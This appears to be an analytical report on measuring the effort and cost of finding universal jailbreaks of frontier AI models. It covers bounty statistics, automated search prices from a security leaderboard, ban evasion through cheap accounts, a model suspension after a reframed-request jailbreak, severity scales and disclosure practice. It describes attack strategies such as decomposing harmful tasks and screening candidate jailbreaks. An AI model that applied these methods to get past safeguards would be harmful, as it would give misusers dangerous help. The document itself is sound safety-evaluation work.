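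Universal jailbreaks seem to take a long time to find in the areas where developers choose to invest in safeguards. Davies attributes the gains more to dedicated engineering, such as separate classifiers, than to smarter models. The same system may take five hours to break for biology and ten minutes for something else, so a time measured for biology can't support a claim about misuse in general.

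The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report from May, also says the jailbreak took about six hours, but describes the result more mildly, as hacking tips. OpenAI changed the safeguards after the jailbreak was found, but the testers couldn't verify the final setup because the version they were given had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before those changes.

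OpenAI gave the institute unusual access for its tests of GPT-5.6. Testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for dangerous answers, see the exact wording of the policy, and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. The search by Timm and colleagues found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had repaired the reported jailbreaks before launch, which may explain part of the difference. But combining known tricks, as that search did, is also a much weaker method than having experts invent new ones with inside information, so its failure to find a jailbreak is poor evidence that such experts would fail too.

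OpenAI claims that its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison alone doesn't give the number of hours needed to find a universal jailbreak for either model.

Expert hours also leave out preparation. The New York Times reporter watched four experts use a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot, and Davies describes two years of such work. A novice starts without these tools, and the UK AI Security Institute expects one to need far longer than seven hours. An expert's time is therefore a cautious lower limit on a lone novice's effort, unless the novice can obtain the expert's tools or the finished jailbreak.

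### What no find in 3,000 hours implies

If testers search for a universal jailbreak without finding one, they know only that success would have taken longer than the time they spent. Statisticians call such a result right-censored. Medical trials produce the same kind of result when some patients are still alive at the end, and the survival analysis methods used for those trials also suit jailbreak searches.

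The simplest model assumes that every hour of searching has the same small chance λ of producing a universal jailbreak. The probability of finding nothing in H hours is then

e^(−λH)

The 95% upper bound on λ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/H, which statisticians call the rule of three. With H = 3,000 hours, the bound is one find per 1,000 hours.

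So 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak support a claim that finding one takes at least about 1,000 hours on average. At that rate, a person has a 10% chance of succeeding within about 105 hours. If testers spent 4,720 hours, the central estimate, the bound improves to one jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The bound for the next generation of classifiers is weaker, at one per 570 hours, only because testers spent less time on them (1,700 hours).

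The same model also applies when testers find universal jailbreaks. With one find in H hours, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.74/H, which gives one universal jailbreak per 780 hours for the public demonstration. Counting all four participants who got through every question raises that bound to one per 400 hours. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak and the demonstration produced one, but the two results are statistically close. Counting the report that exploited the 128-token error would raise the bounty's bound from one per 1,000 hours to one per 630.

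### Why the rate is probably not constant

The demonstration gives some reason to doubt that the rate is constant. If the four successes had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance that all four came in the last two would be (2/7)^4, or 0.7%. Participants may have worked harder at the end, since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. If they put in half of their total hours in the last two days, the chance rises to about 6%. Still, the simplest explanation is that participants learned as they went.

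Adding up hours across people is misleading if they learn as they work. The bounty's 3,000 hours came from 183 active people, or about 16 hours each. If the chance of success per hour is constant, this is as informative as one person working for 3,000 hours. If the chance of success in the next hour instead grows in proportion to the hours a person has already spent, the probability that one person finds nothing in t hours is e^(−a·t²), where the constant a describes how fast the chance grows. If all 183 people spent 16.4 hours each and found nothing, the 95% upper bound on a is 3/(183 × 16.4²), or about 0.00006. At that value, half of all people who kept going would succeed within about 107 hours, which is less than three weeks of full-time work. Under the constant-rate bound, half would succeed within about 690 hours. The bounty's total hours can't distinguish between these two cases.

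Differences in skill have a similar effect. If only nine of the 183 were skilled enough to find a universal jailbreak, only about 150 hours of searching are relevant, and the bound for people like them is one find per 50 hours. This may explain why hundreds of bounty hunters can fail while the institute's experts always succeed, though the two groups also had different systems and different access.

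The result also depends on how much participants are paid and what they are paid for. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for a specialist. Sharma and colleagues note that participants were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer, so they had little reason to develop stronger attacks.

The hours are uncertain. The team divided the logs into fixed periods and counted a whole period if the participant had used the system at all during it. This overstates short visits and misses time spent thinking away from the keyboard. The team meant the survey to correct for both errors, but warned that people may overstate their hours. If they did, the search took less time than reported and the bound is weaker.

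Participants may also withhold a discovery to use it, sell it, or save it for a better-paid contest. If people report only half of their discoveries, 3,000 hours without a report supports an upper limit of one discovery per 500 hours, rather than one per 1,000.

Some test conditions instead make the measured time shorter than a novice's would be. Participants got feedback that a real attacker lacks, and they knew how the system was built. These advantages make the estimate more cautious, but nobody has measured how much they help, so a developer can't assume that they outweigh the effects of learning, skill and unreported finds.

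### Many people searching at once

A long average search time is little reassurance if many people search at once. If k people work independently at the same constant rate λ, the average time to the first find is 1/(kλ). At one find per 1,000 hours, a person working 40 hours a week needs 25 weeks on average. With a hundred people, the first find takes an average of ten hours, or little more than a working day. The public demonstration involved about 3,700 hours of work in one week, which would take one full-time worker almost two years.

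If people learn as they search, a crowd gains less because each person has less time to learn. In the learning example above, one person would have an even chance of finding a jailbreak after 107 hours, while 100 people would have an even chance of a first find after 10.7 hours each. That is ten times sooner but takes ten times the total effort. In practice, a crowd is also more likely to include someone with exceptional skill.

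Anyone making a risk argument therefore has to state whose time they are using. If 500 would-be attackers each search for ten hours, at an average rate of one find per 1,000 hours, each has only a 1% chance of success, but about five will succeed. The other 495 still have no jailbreak if those five keep their methods private, but if one of them publishes, the relevant figure for everyone is the time to the group's first find, about two hours.

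### Time-to-first-jailbreak curves

A total number of hours leaves out when the successes came and how long each unsuccessful person kept trying. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses survival analysis to keep some of this information. It studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An automated attacker breaks a harmful task into harmless-looking steps and guides the agent through them, changing its approach after each refusal. The attacker tries up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, and stops when one completes the task.

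For each task, the researchers record the number S of the first successful strategy, or infinity if none of the ten works. The discovery curve is the probability that S is at most s, for s from 1 to 10. A steep curve means that the attacker soon finds a way through. To summarise it in one number, they add up its heights:

RMJD = P(S ≤ 1) + P(S ≤ 2) + … + P(S ≤ 10)

RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose an attacker eventually succeeds on half of the tasks against each of two models. Against the first model, every success comes on the first strategy, so the RMJD is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Against the second, every success comes on the sixth, so the RMJD is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The final attack success rate is 50% for both, but the second model takes much more work to jailbreak.

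The researchers also estimate hazard ratios, which show how much a factor multiplies the chance that the next strategy succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. They use these ratios to compare attacks in different languages and find that less common languages don't consistently make attacks more successful. The same method could quantify the corrections that bounties need by comparing experts with novices, or testers who see the classifiers' labels with testers who don't.

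In one of their tests, the open-weight model Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 for completing harmful tasks from single prompts, 67.8 when the attacker had five strategies, and 72.7 with ten, so the second five strategies added only 4.9 points. The chance of further success seems to fall as the search continues, probably because attacks succeed on the easy tasks first, whereas in the public demonstration it seemed to rise. A developer can't know in advance which pattern its own system will show.

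Talokar and colleagues measure the first success on one task, not a universal jailbreak, and count strategies instead of hours. To adapt the method, a bounty organiser would record how many hours each participant searched before finding a technique that met the stated definition or giving up. A participant who gave up after 20 hours would count as unsuccessful for those 20 hours and then drop out of the calculation. Anthropic already had usage logs for each participant, so it could have drawn such a curve. The curve would still end at the longest individual search, so if nobody worked for more than 60 hours, it couldn't show what a person would find in 200.

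## Dollar cost of a universal jailbreak under automated search

A person searching for jailbreaks by hand can try only so many prompts in an hour, so hours roughly measure their effort. A script can run unattended and send 10,000 prompts in an afternoon or spread them over a month. Most of the human work goes into building the tool, which then takes almost no effort to reuse. The seven hours that Davies reports for one leading system therefore leave out much of the effort behind the result, and a team with a faster tool might need far less time for the same search.

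Money is a better unit for automated search, and in a safety case it can be compared with an attacker's budget, such as the $30,000 limit for the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. In FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026, Timm and colleagues measure how much an attacker pays in API fees before finding one universal jailbreak for a domain. This excludes the attacker's time and the cost of the toolkit, which they assume he already has.

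### How the price is calculated

The attacker in this calculation has a large pool of candidates, each a fixed combination of known tricks. He picks one at random and tests it on harmful requests from one domain, such as chemistry. If it proves unreliable he picks another, and he stops at the first that works on at least 75% of requests. His expected bill is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

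The price per attempt is the fee for one request and its answer. It depends on the length of both and on the provider's rates.

The attacker keeps the average number of attempts per candidate low by screening each candidate on 8 requests and discarding it unless at least 4 succeed. A candidate that works on 75% of requests passes this screen about 97% of the time, while one that works on 10% passes about once in 200 times. He then runs each survivor on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, to confirm that it is universal. If a share s of candidates survives the screen, the average is 8 + 95s attempts per candidate.

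A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest sample that lets the attacker tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with an 80% chance of accepting the better candidate and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the worse one. However, Timm and colleagues set the pass mark at 78 successes out of 103, and a candidate with a true rate of exactly 75% reaches that almost half the time. Keeping the error at 5% would require a pass mark of about 85 successes. This matters little in practice, because a technique that works on 74% of requests is about as useful to an attacker as one that works on 76%.

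The team had only 72 requests per domain, so it did not run the 103-request test. It ran every candidate on 8 requests per domain, the survivors on another 24, and those that survived again on all 72. From the measured success rates, it calculated each candidate's chance of passing the attacker's two tests. Under this formula, a candidate that worked on 80% of requests counts as almost one universal jailbreak, one that worked on 75% as about a third of one, and one that worked on 70% as close to zero. The number of candidates the attacker must try is the size of the pool divided by the sum of these chances.

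In an invented example, an attempt costs $0.05, 5% of candidates pass the screen, and the attacker confirms 2% of all candidates as universal. Each candidate takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts on average, or about $0.64. He needs 50 candidates on average, so the search costs about $32, with $20 for screening and $12 for confirmation. If he skipped the screen and ran each of the 50 candidates on all 103 requests, he would pay about $258.

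The example assumes that the working candidates are all different. Ten working candidates in a thousand might be ten separate ideas or ten small variations of one idea. Timm and colleagues measure how many components the working candidates share and raise the estimated cost when the overlap is large. They reason that a search is less likely to find one cluster of similar candidates than one of many scattered candidates.

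This correction seems mistaken for an attacker who draws candidates at random. If ten in a thousand work, he needs roughly a hundred draws to find one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. Their similarity matters more to the developer, who might be able to fix all ten at once, and to anyone who starts searching after that fix. A risk argument should err on the side of caution, but this correction can only make a safeguard look more expensive to beat.

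### Prices by model and domain

These are the estimated prices for an attacker who screens before he confirms:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
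| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Without the screen, the search costs $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 outside biology and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The screen takes the attacker little effort and makes the search roughly five to eleven times cheaper.

The report's summary gives lower prices than the table, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Timm and colleagues calculated them differently. They divided everything they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which was 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted a technique if it was universal in any of the five domains, whereas the table gives the cost of a jailbreak for a particular domain. The summary's average also includes neither the 103-request confirmation nor the correction for near-duplicates.

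The two methods can also rank domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with a price of $24. In the table, cyber is its most expensive domain after biology, at $206. The $24 appears to be a simple average for cyber alone. The gap may exist because the random search found many cyber jailbreaks that were near-copies of each other or only just reached 75%. Timm and colleagues correctly say that the choice of method doesn't change the order of the models, but it would change which domain a developer repairs first.

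The cost of a jailbreak in API fees also depends partly on what the provider charges. If a provider doubled its fees, its model would cost twice as much to jailbreak, although the safeguards would be no better. The averages imply that the team spent about $3,650 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each search covered 1,000 candidates, so the team spent about $3.65 and $5.00 per candidate. This difference explains some of the gap between $58 and $278, but most of it arises because candidates were 3.5 times as likely to work on Grok 4.5.

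Biology is the exception for both of the weaker models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, suggests in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that developers started with biology, that their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and that safeguards take about a year of repeated work to become ready for use. He adds that harmful requests are easier to distinguish from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry. Grok's history fits the idea that developers harden particular domains. Expert-guided combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

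### Expert guidance

The expert-guided search found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search, with 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the results of both searches to get totals of 448 and 249. The totals hide how much the expert helped, because the expert-guided pool had only 500 candidates and the random pool had 1,000:

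| Model | Random candidates that were universal | Expert-guided candidates that were universal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% | 26 |

If 77% of candidates work, an attacker usually needs to try only one or two. His fees are then little more than the cost of one confirmation test, about $5 at the hypothetical price of $0.05 an attempt. His main expense is the expert's knowledge, which the metric leaves out. The expert wasn't trying to minimise the cost, since the 500 candidates had to cover 23 basic approaches evenly and weren't tailored to any model or domain.

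The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had already found. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A cheap random search therefore seems to be a good way to identify the weak domains of a model that has visible weaknesses. The comparison can't show whether an expert would get further against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by inventing something new, because this expert used the same building blocks as the random search.

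### Errors by the judge

The automated judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall, ranging from 11.4% in cyber to 33.3% in biology. These misses make jailbreaks look rarer, and therefore more expensive, than they are.

The judge's miss rate in biology is high enough to cast some doubt on the finding that there were no universal jailbreaks there. If a technique worked on all 72 biology requests and the judge missed a third of the successes, the technique would be credited with 48, short of the 54 needed for a universal jailbreak. So if misses were spread evenly, even a perfect technique would fail the test. They evidently aren't, because the same judge credited ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. It also credited universal explosives jailbreaks against both of the weaker models, despite missing 26.9% of successes in that area. The judge probably recognises complete answers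 more reliably than partial ones, but it could easily have rejected a biology technique with a true success rate of 80% or 90%.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. Those rates are weak evidence about the stronger models. The team labelled 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, but after a second review they counted none as a real jailbreak, so they couldn't measure how many the judge would miss.

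### How far the prices depend on the settings

Timm and colleagues recalculated each model's median price over the five domains with other settings, and the order of the models never changed. At the standard settings, the median is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they varied the screen from 1 to 30 requests, the median ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $979 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

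The price also depends heavily on the confirmation test. The attacker needs from 21 to 441 requests, depending on how finely he wants to distinguish success rates, and the price rises roughly in proportion to the number of requests. A stricter definition of "universal" lowers the price. By the team's formula, an attacker needs 142 requests to confirm a 60% success rate but only 25 to confirm a 90% rate, and this saving outweighs the greater rarity of candidates that succeed 90% of the time.

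Part of the price therefore goes to statistical proof, which a real attacker may not want. An attacker who needs 50 answers can start asking real questions as soon as a candidate passes the screen, and switch to another if it stops working. The absolute prices depend too much on such choices to serve as exact costs. For attackers without the toolkit, Timm and colleagues present the prices only as a relative measure of difficulty.

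The model's settings can affect the cost of a jailbreak as much as the attacker's do. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning level, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that in Cisco's tests, attacks over several turns succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and about half as often with it. If the provider lets users choose the setting, the relevant cost is that of a jailbreak at the weakest one.

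Few other testers publish prices that could confirm FAR.AI's or extend them to newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models in chemistry and biology, but it reports the chance of a break within one attempt, which doesn't show what a reusable technique would cost.

### What "over $14,200" means

If no candidate is universal, the price formula divides by zero. Timm and colleagues then use the rule of three, which treats the pool as if it contained three universal jailbreaks. This gives a lower bound on the price instead of an estimate.

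They interpret the bound as 95% confidence that an attacker must spend at least $14,200. That is too strong, because the formula gives an average, and some attackers will succeed for less. If the average cost is exactly $14,200 and every dollar has the same chance of success, one attacker in ten succeeds after spending about $1,500 or less. An attacker who spends the novice's $30,000 has an 88% chance of success. To show that spending $30,000 gives an attacker at most a 10% chance, a developer would need a lower bound of about $285,000, which would take an unsuccessful search about twenty times as large.

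The exact amount is also doubtful. By the formula, the bound should vary with the price per attempt, which differs between models. It should also be much higher for an attacker who skips the screen, because he runs 103 requests per candidate, while an attacker who uses it may need only 8. Yet Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every model and both attackers, without explaining why. The more solid result is that none of the 1,500 candidates was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

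Even that result covers only a small fraction of the more than 100 million combinations that the toolkit's 67 building blocks can form. Finding no universal jailbreak in a random sample of 1,000 is compatible with up to 0.3% of all combinations being universal, and 0.3% would be more than 300,000 jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker drawing at random would need more than 300 tries on average, but one who knows which combinations are likely to work might need very few.

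The bound also excludes attacks that adapt to the target model's behaviour. Every candidate in the pool is fixed in advance, including any follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The $14,200 bound therefore applies only to random search through this pool with this toolkit.

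Cisco's results suggest that a model's resistance to fixed attacks does not reliably predict its resistance to adaptive ones. Single prompts succeeded against Anthropic's models only a few per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 11–16% when attackers could adapt over a conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of all 15 models under adaptive attack, about 8%. These are success rates on Cisco's own requests, so they can't be converted into prices for a universal jailbreak.

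FAR.AI's random and expert-guided searches found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found one for cyber in six hours before the model's release. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, so both results may be correct. At an assumed $200 an hour, the experts' time would have cost $1,200, excluding their tools. Gleave estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At the same rate, three 40-hour weeks would cost $24,000, which is within the novice's budget if he can find an expert willing to sell.

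Testers should report how many classifier flags an automated search sets off as well as its dollar cost, because a developer can count how often its classifiers flag a customer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that automated optimisation can defeat even the strongest classifiers but sets off many flags in the process.

In the invented $32 search, the attacker makes about 640 attempts. Suppose the developer flags 500 of them. As in the earlier example of bans, it closes each account after five flags, and a new account costs $50. The attacker then needs 100 accounts, which cost $5,000, more than 150 times his API fees. At $1 each, the accounts would cost only $100. Gleave considers bans weak at present because resellers provide cheap replacement accounts. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without requiring proof of identity.

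## What happens after a jailbreak is found: sharing, severity and repair

The hours and dollars above measure what it takes to be the first person to find a jailbreak, but most misusers would be happy to use one that somebody else found. "Time to jailbreak" therefore conflates three quantities. Discovery effort is what it takes to find a working technique. Acquisition effort is what it takes a misuser to get a technique that somebody else has found, by reading a forum or paying a seller. Persistence is how long the technique works before the developer repairs the safeguard.

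A misuser will either search for a jailbreak or get one from someone else, whichever takes less effort. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and the finder posts it online. The next person may need only ten minutes to find the post, and would need the same ten minutes if the original search had taken 10,000 hours. A long search delays the first post but does not protect against people who can read it.

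Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a criminal who posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum and was selling an attack tool with built-in jailbreaks less than three months later. The seller's advertising doesn't prove that the tool works well, but his customers wouldn't need to know how to jailbreak anything.

How long a jailbreak technique keeps working determines how many a misuser needs. If his project takes 60 days, he needs answers throughout, and each technique lasts ten days, he needs six techniques. Finding them himself would take 6,000 hours at 1,000 hours each, but getting them from a forum would take one hour at ten minutes each. Fast repair is therefore a strong defence against a misuser who works alone, but a weak one if he has a steady supply of new techniques. It also does nothing against a misuser who can ask all his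 questions on the first day.

### The example safety case's response plan

Clymer and colleagues include acquiring jailbreaks from others in their test. Their red team keeps working after the model's release, for months if necessary, and may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets with as much money as a novice would have. If somebody posts a working jailbreak, the red team should find it about as quickly as a misuser would, and the measured evasion cost curve (the time needed to get a given number of harmful requests answered) then falls. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks once a novice could afford them. A seller can sell the same jailbreak again, so this helps only if the developer then fixes the weakness.

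The developer's daily updates complicate the test, because a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get answers to every request on the list in an afternoon, before any repair. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, because work on the project takes up the rest of their time. So during the test, the developer makes repairs after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If every repair worked, a novice who needed 50 answers would need 17 days and 17 different jailbreaks.

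Repairs may not work well, since a slightly altered jailbreak might get past the updated classifiers. Red-teamers may also find too few jailbreaks to show how well repairs work. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make several edited versions of each jailbreak and give them to different red-teamers, which yields more data from each one.

Once the tests predict that risk will rise above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times and make slow progress while the safeguards work. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant helps everyone as much as it would without safeguards. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep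 their progress and continue at the faster pace. Averaged over many runs, the risk climbs to a higher level, and in the published example it takes three months to cross T.

A one-month response therefore fits within the three months if the developer notices the jailbreak within the first two. A technique that circulates privately for ten weeks would leave less than a month to respond.

All these durations are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and describe the underlying calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which seems optimistic for a widely publicized jailbreak. Twice as many attempts would double the expected harm, and risk would cross T sooner.

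The three-month delay exists only because the hypothetical attack takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question. They also find this kind of safety case hard to justify when a few requests are enough. In either situation, the harm may be done before the developer has anything to repair, so the argument has to rest on how hard the jailbreak is to find or obtain.

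### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Cyberattacks can be fast in this way because a model can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and run it without laboratory work. This may partly explain why the US government reacted so quickly to the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials had discussed their concerns through back channels, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic then took the most drastic step in the plan above and cut off access for everyone.

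Anthropic reports that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* adds that the researchers had rephrased a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code.

People who knew of this finding disagreed about how serious it was. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* relays complaints that officials made to the news site Axios. One accused Anthropic of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. No current model could be released by that standard, since people who work closely with these models know that all of them can be jailbroken. Part of the dispute was about procedure, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government set up a clearinghouse that could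 have approved it.

Anthropic classed Amazon's jailbreak as minor, a category it distinguishes from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. To leave a safety margin around dangerous requests, its classifiers deliberately block many that are probably harmless, and Anthropic said this jailbreak fell within that margin. As evidence, it reported that all eight other models it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

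In an open letter, more than 100 security experts and technology executives also asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models are good at finding software flaws but not uniquely good. This conflicts with Anthropic's case for Fable 5, which assumes that the underlying model is better at this than any other. If the experts are right, the safeguards matter little for this risk.

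Each side could cite a different result in its support: a block rate below 100%, a search that had found no universal jailbreak, or a lack of uplift from this finding. All three can be true at once, and none settles whether the government should have restricted the model.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and the same technique might have found harder ones in other software. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to the underlying model, but to confirm this, an outsider would need to know which other programs the testers tried.

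The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had repaired the weakness with its new classifier, which also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the controls because of the old safeguards.

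The repair probably didn't reduce the risk much. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the repair greatly improved the block rate for this technique while leaving attackers about as capable as before.

SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department has kept the right to reimpose the controls. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House has talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for judging the cyber risks of frontier models but doesn't plan to publish the details. Companies and outside researchers may therefore find it hard to predict which jailbreak would lead to another suspension.

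### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with other companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

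Both scales score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Anthropic's draft, from low to high | Frontier Model Forum 1.0, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | From nothing beyond existing tools to expert-level output | From nothing beyond existing tools to roughly what the model can do without safeguards |
| Breadth | From a single vulnerability to many tasks or targets | From one action or target to at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
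| Ease of weaponization | From skilled prompting with many retries to success on the first or second try | From constant steering by an expert to automated use by a novice |
| Discoverability | From months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter, to public knowledge | From great expense or privileged access to something anyone can look up |

In Anthropic's draft, the sum of the four scores sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the level set by the sum but not lower it. They might raise it because a narrow technique has revealed one severe flaw in widely used software, because no repair is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

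The draft separates two kinds of skill that a count of hours combines. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so the score falls if an expert has to pick the few working answers out of many bad ones. Ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting a model, and is judged assuming the attacker already has the recipe. A jailbreak could therefore score high on one and low on the other, for example if it produces expert-level attacks but is hard to operate.

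The scale measures a jailbreak's consequences, which search time does not. Suppose testers find two jailbreaks, each after six hours. One gets the model to find flaws that any scanner would detect, so it is rated CJS-0. The other produces new attacks on well-defended systems and could be rated critical. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, by contrast, scores a technique on the shares of vendors and models it works on, how many subjects it can be adapted to, and how faithful the answers are, but not on whether the answers give an attacker anything new. In its worked example, a technique that affects three of five vendors scores 6.95 out of 10.

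Several parts of the CJS score depend on judgement, such as how far an answer goes beyond existing tools and when two tasks count as distinct. Assessors can't lower the final level, but they can score capability gain as zero at the start, which ends the scoring. If Anthropic applied the scale to Amazon's finding and relied on its own comparison with weaker models, the result would presumably be CJS-0. An outsider who doubted that comparison could reach a higher level with the same rules. The Forum's version also gives capability gain the most weight, as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so somebody independent still needs to assess capability gain even when everyone uses the same scale.

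Another weakness of the draft is that its wording allows a discoverability score of zero for a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, even if someone else could find it in ten minutes. Keeping the jailbreak confidential makes others less likely to learn it from the reporter, but doesn't make it harder to discover independently. The score would also have to change once somebody posted the technique. The draft has no separate axis for persistence and treats it only as a possible reason to raise the level.

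The scale's main limitation for a risk argument is that its levels don't correspond to amounts of harm. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A CJS-4 jailbreak is therefore 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if "several" means three, and 125 times if it means five. Converting either ratio into expected deaths or dollars would require a value for CJS-1. The scale also grades individual jailbreaks, so a model with none reported gets no score, whether it is robust or untested.

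The scale is better suited to deciding which repairs are urgent. Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum's framework as a way to help developers identify the weaknesses that need attention. Anthropic plans to use its version the same way, and promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can repair a jailbreak sooner if the finder has somewhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google directs users to in-product feedback buttons, which have no place to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal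 jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Someone who finds a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons must first be admitted to OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after they have been repaired. Secrecy before the repair protects the public, because misusers could easily copy a published technique, but secrecy after the repair is harder to justify. The agreements may also prevent a finder from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, in which case the technique could keep working there after the first company has fixed it.

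Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But it pays nothing, so a finder who cares mainly about money has a reason to sell elsewhere.

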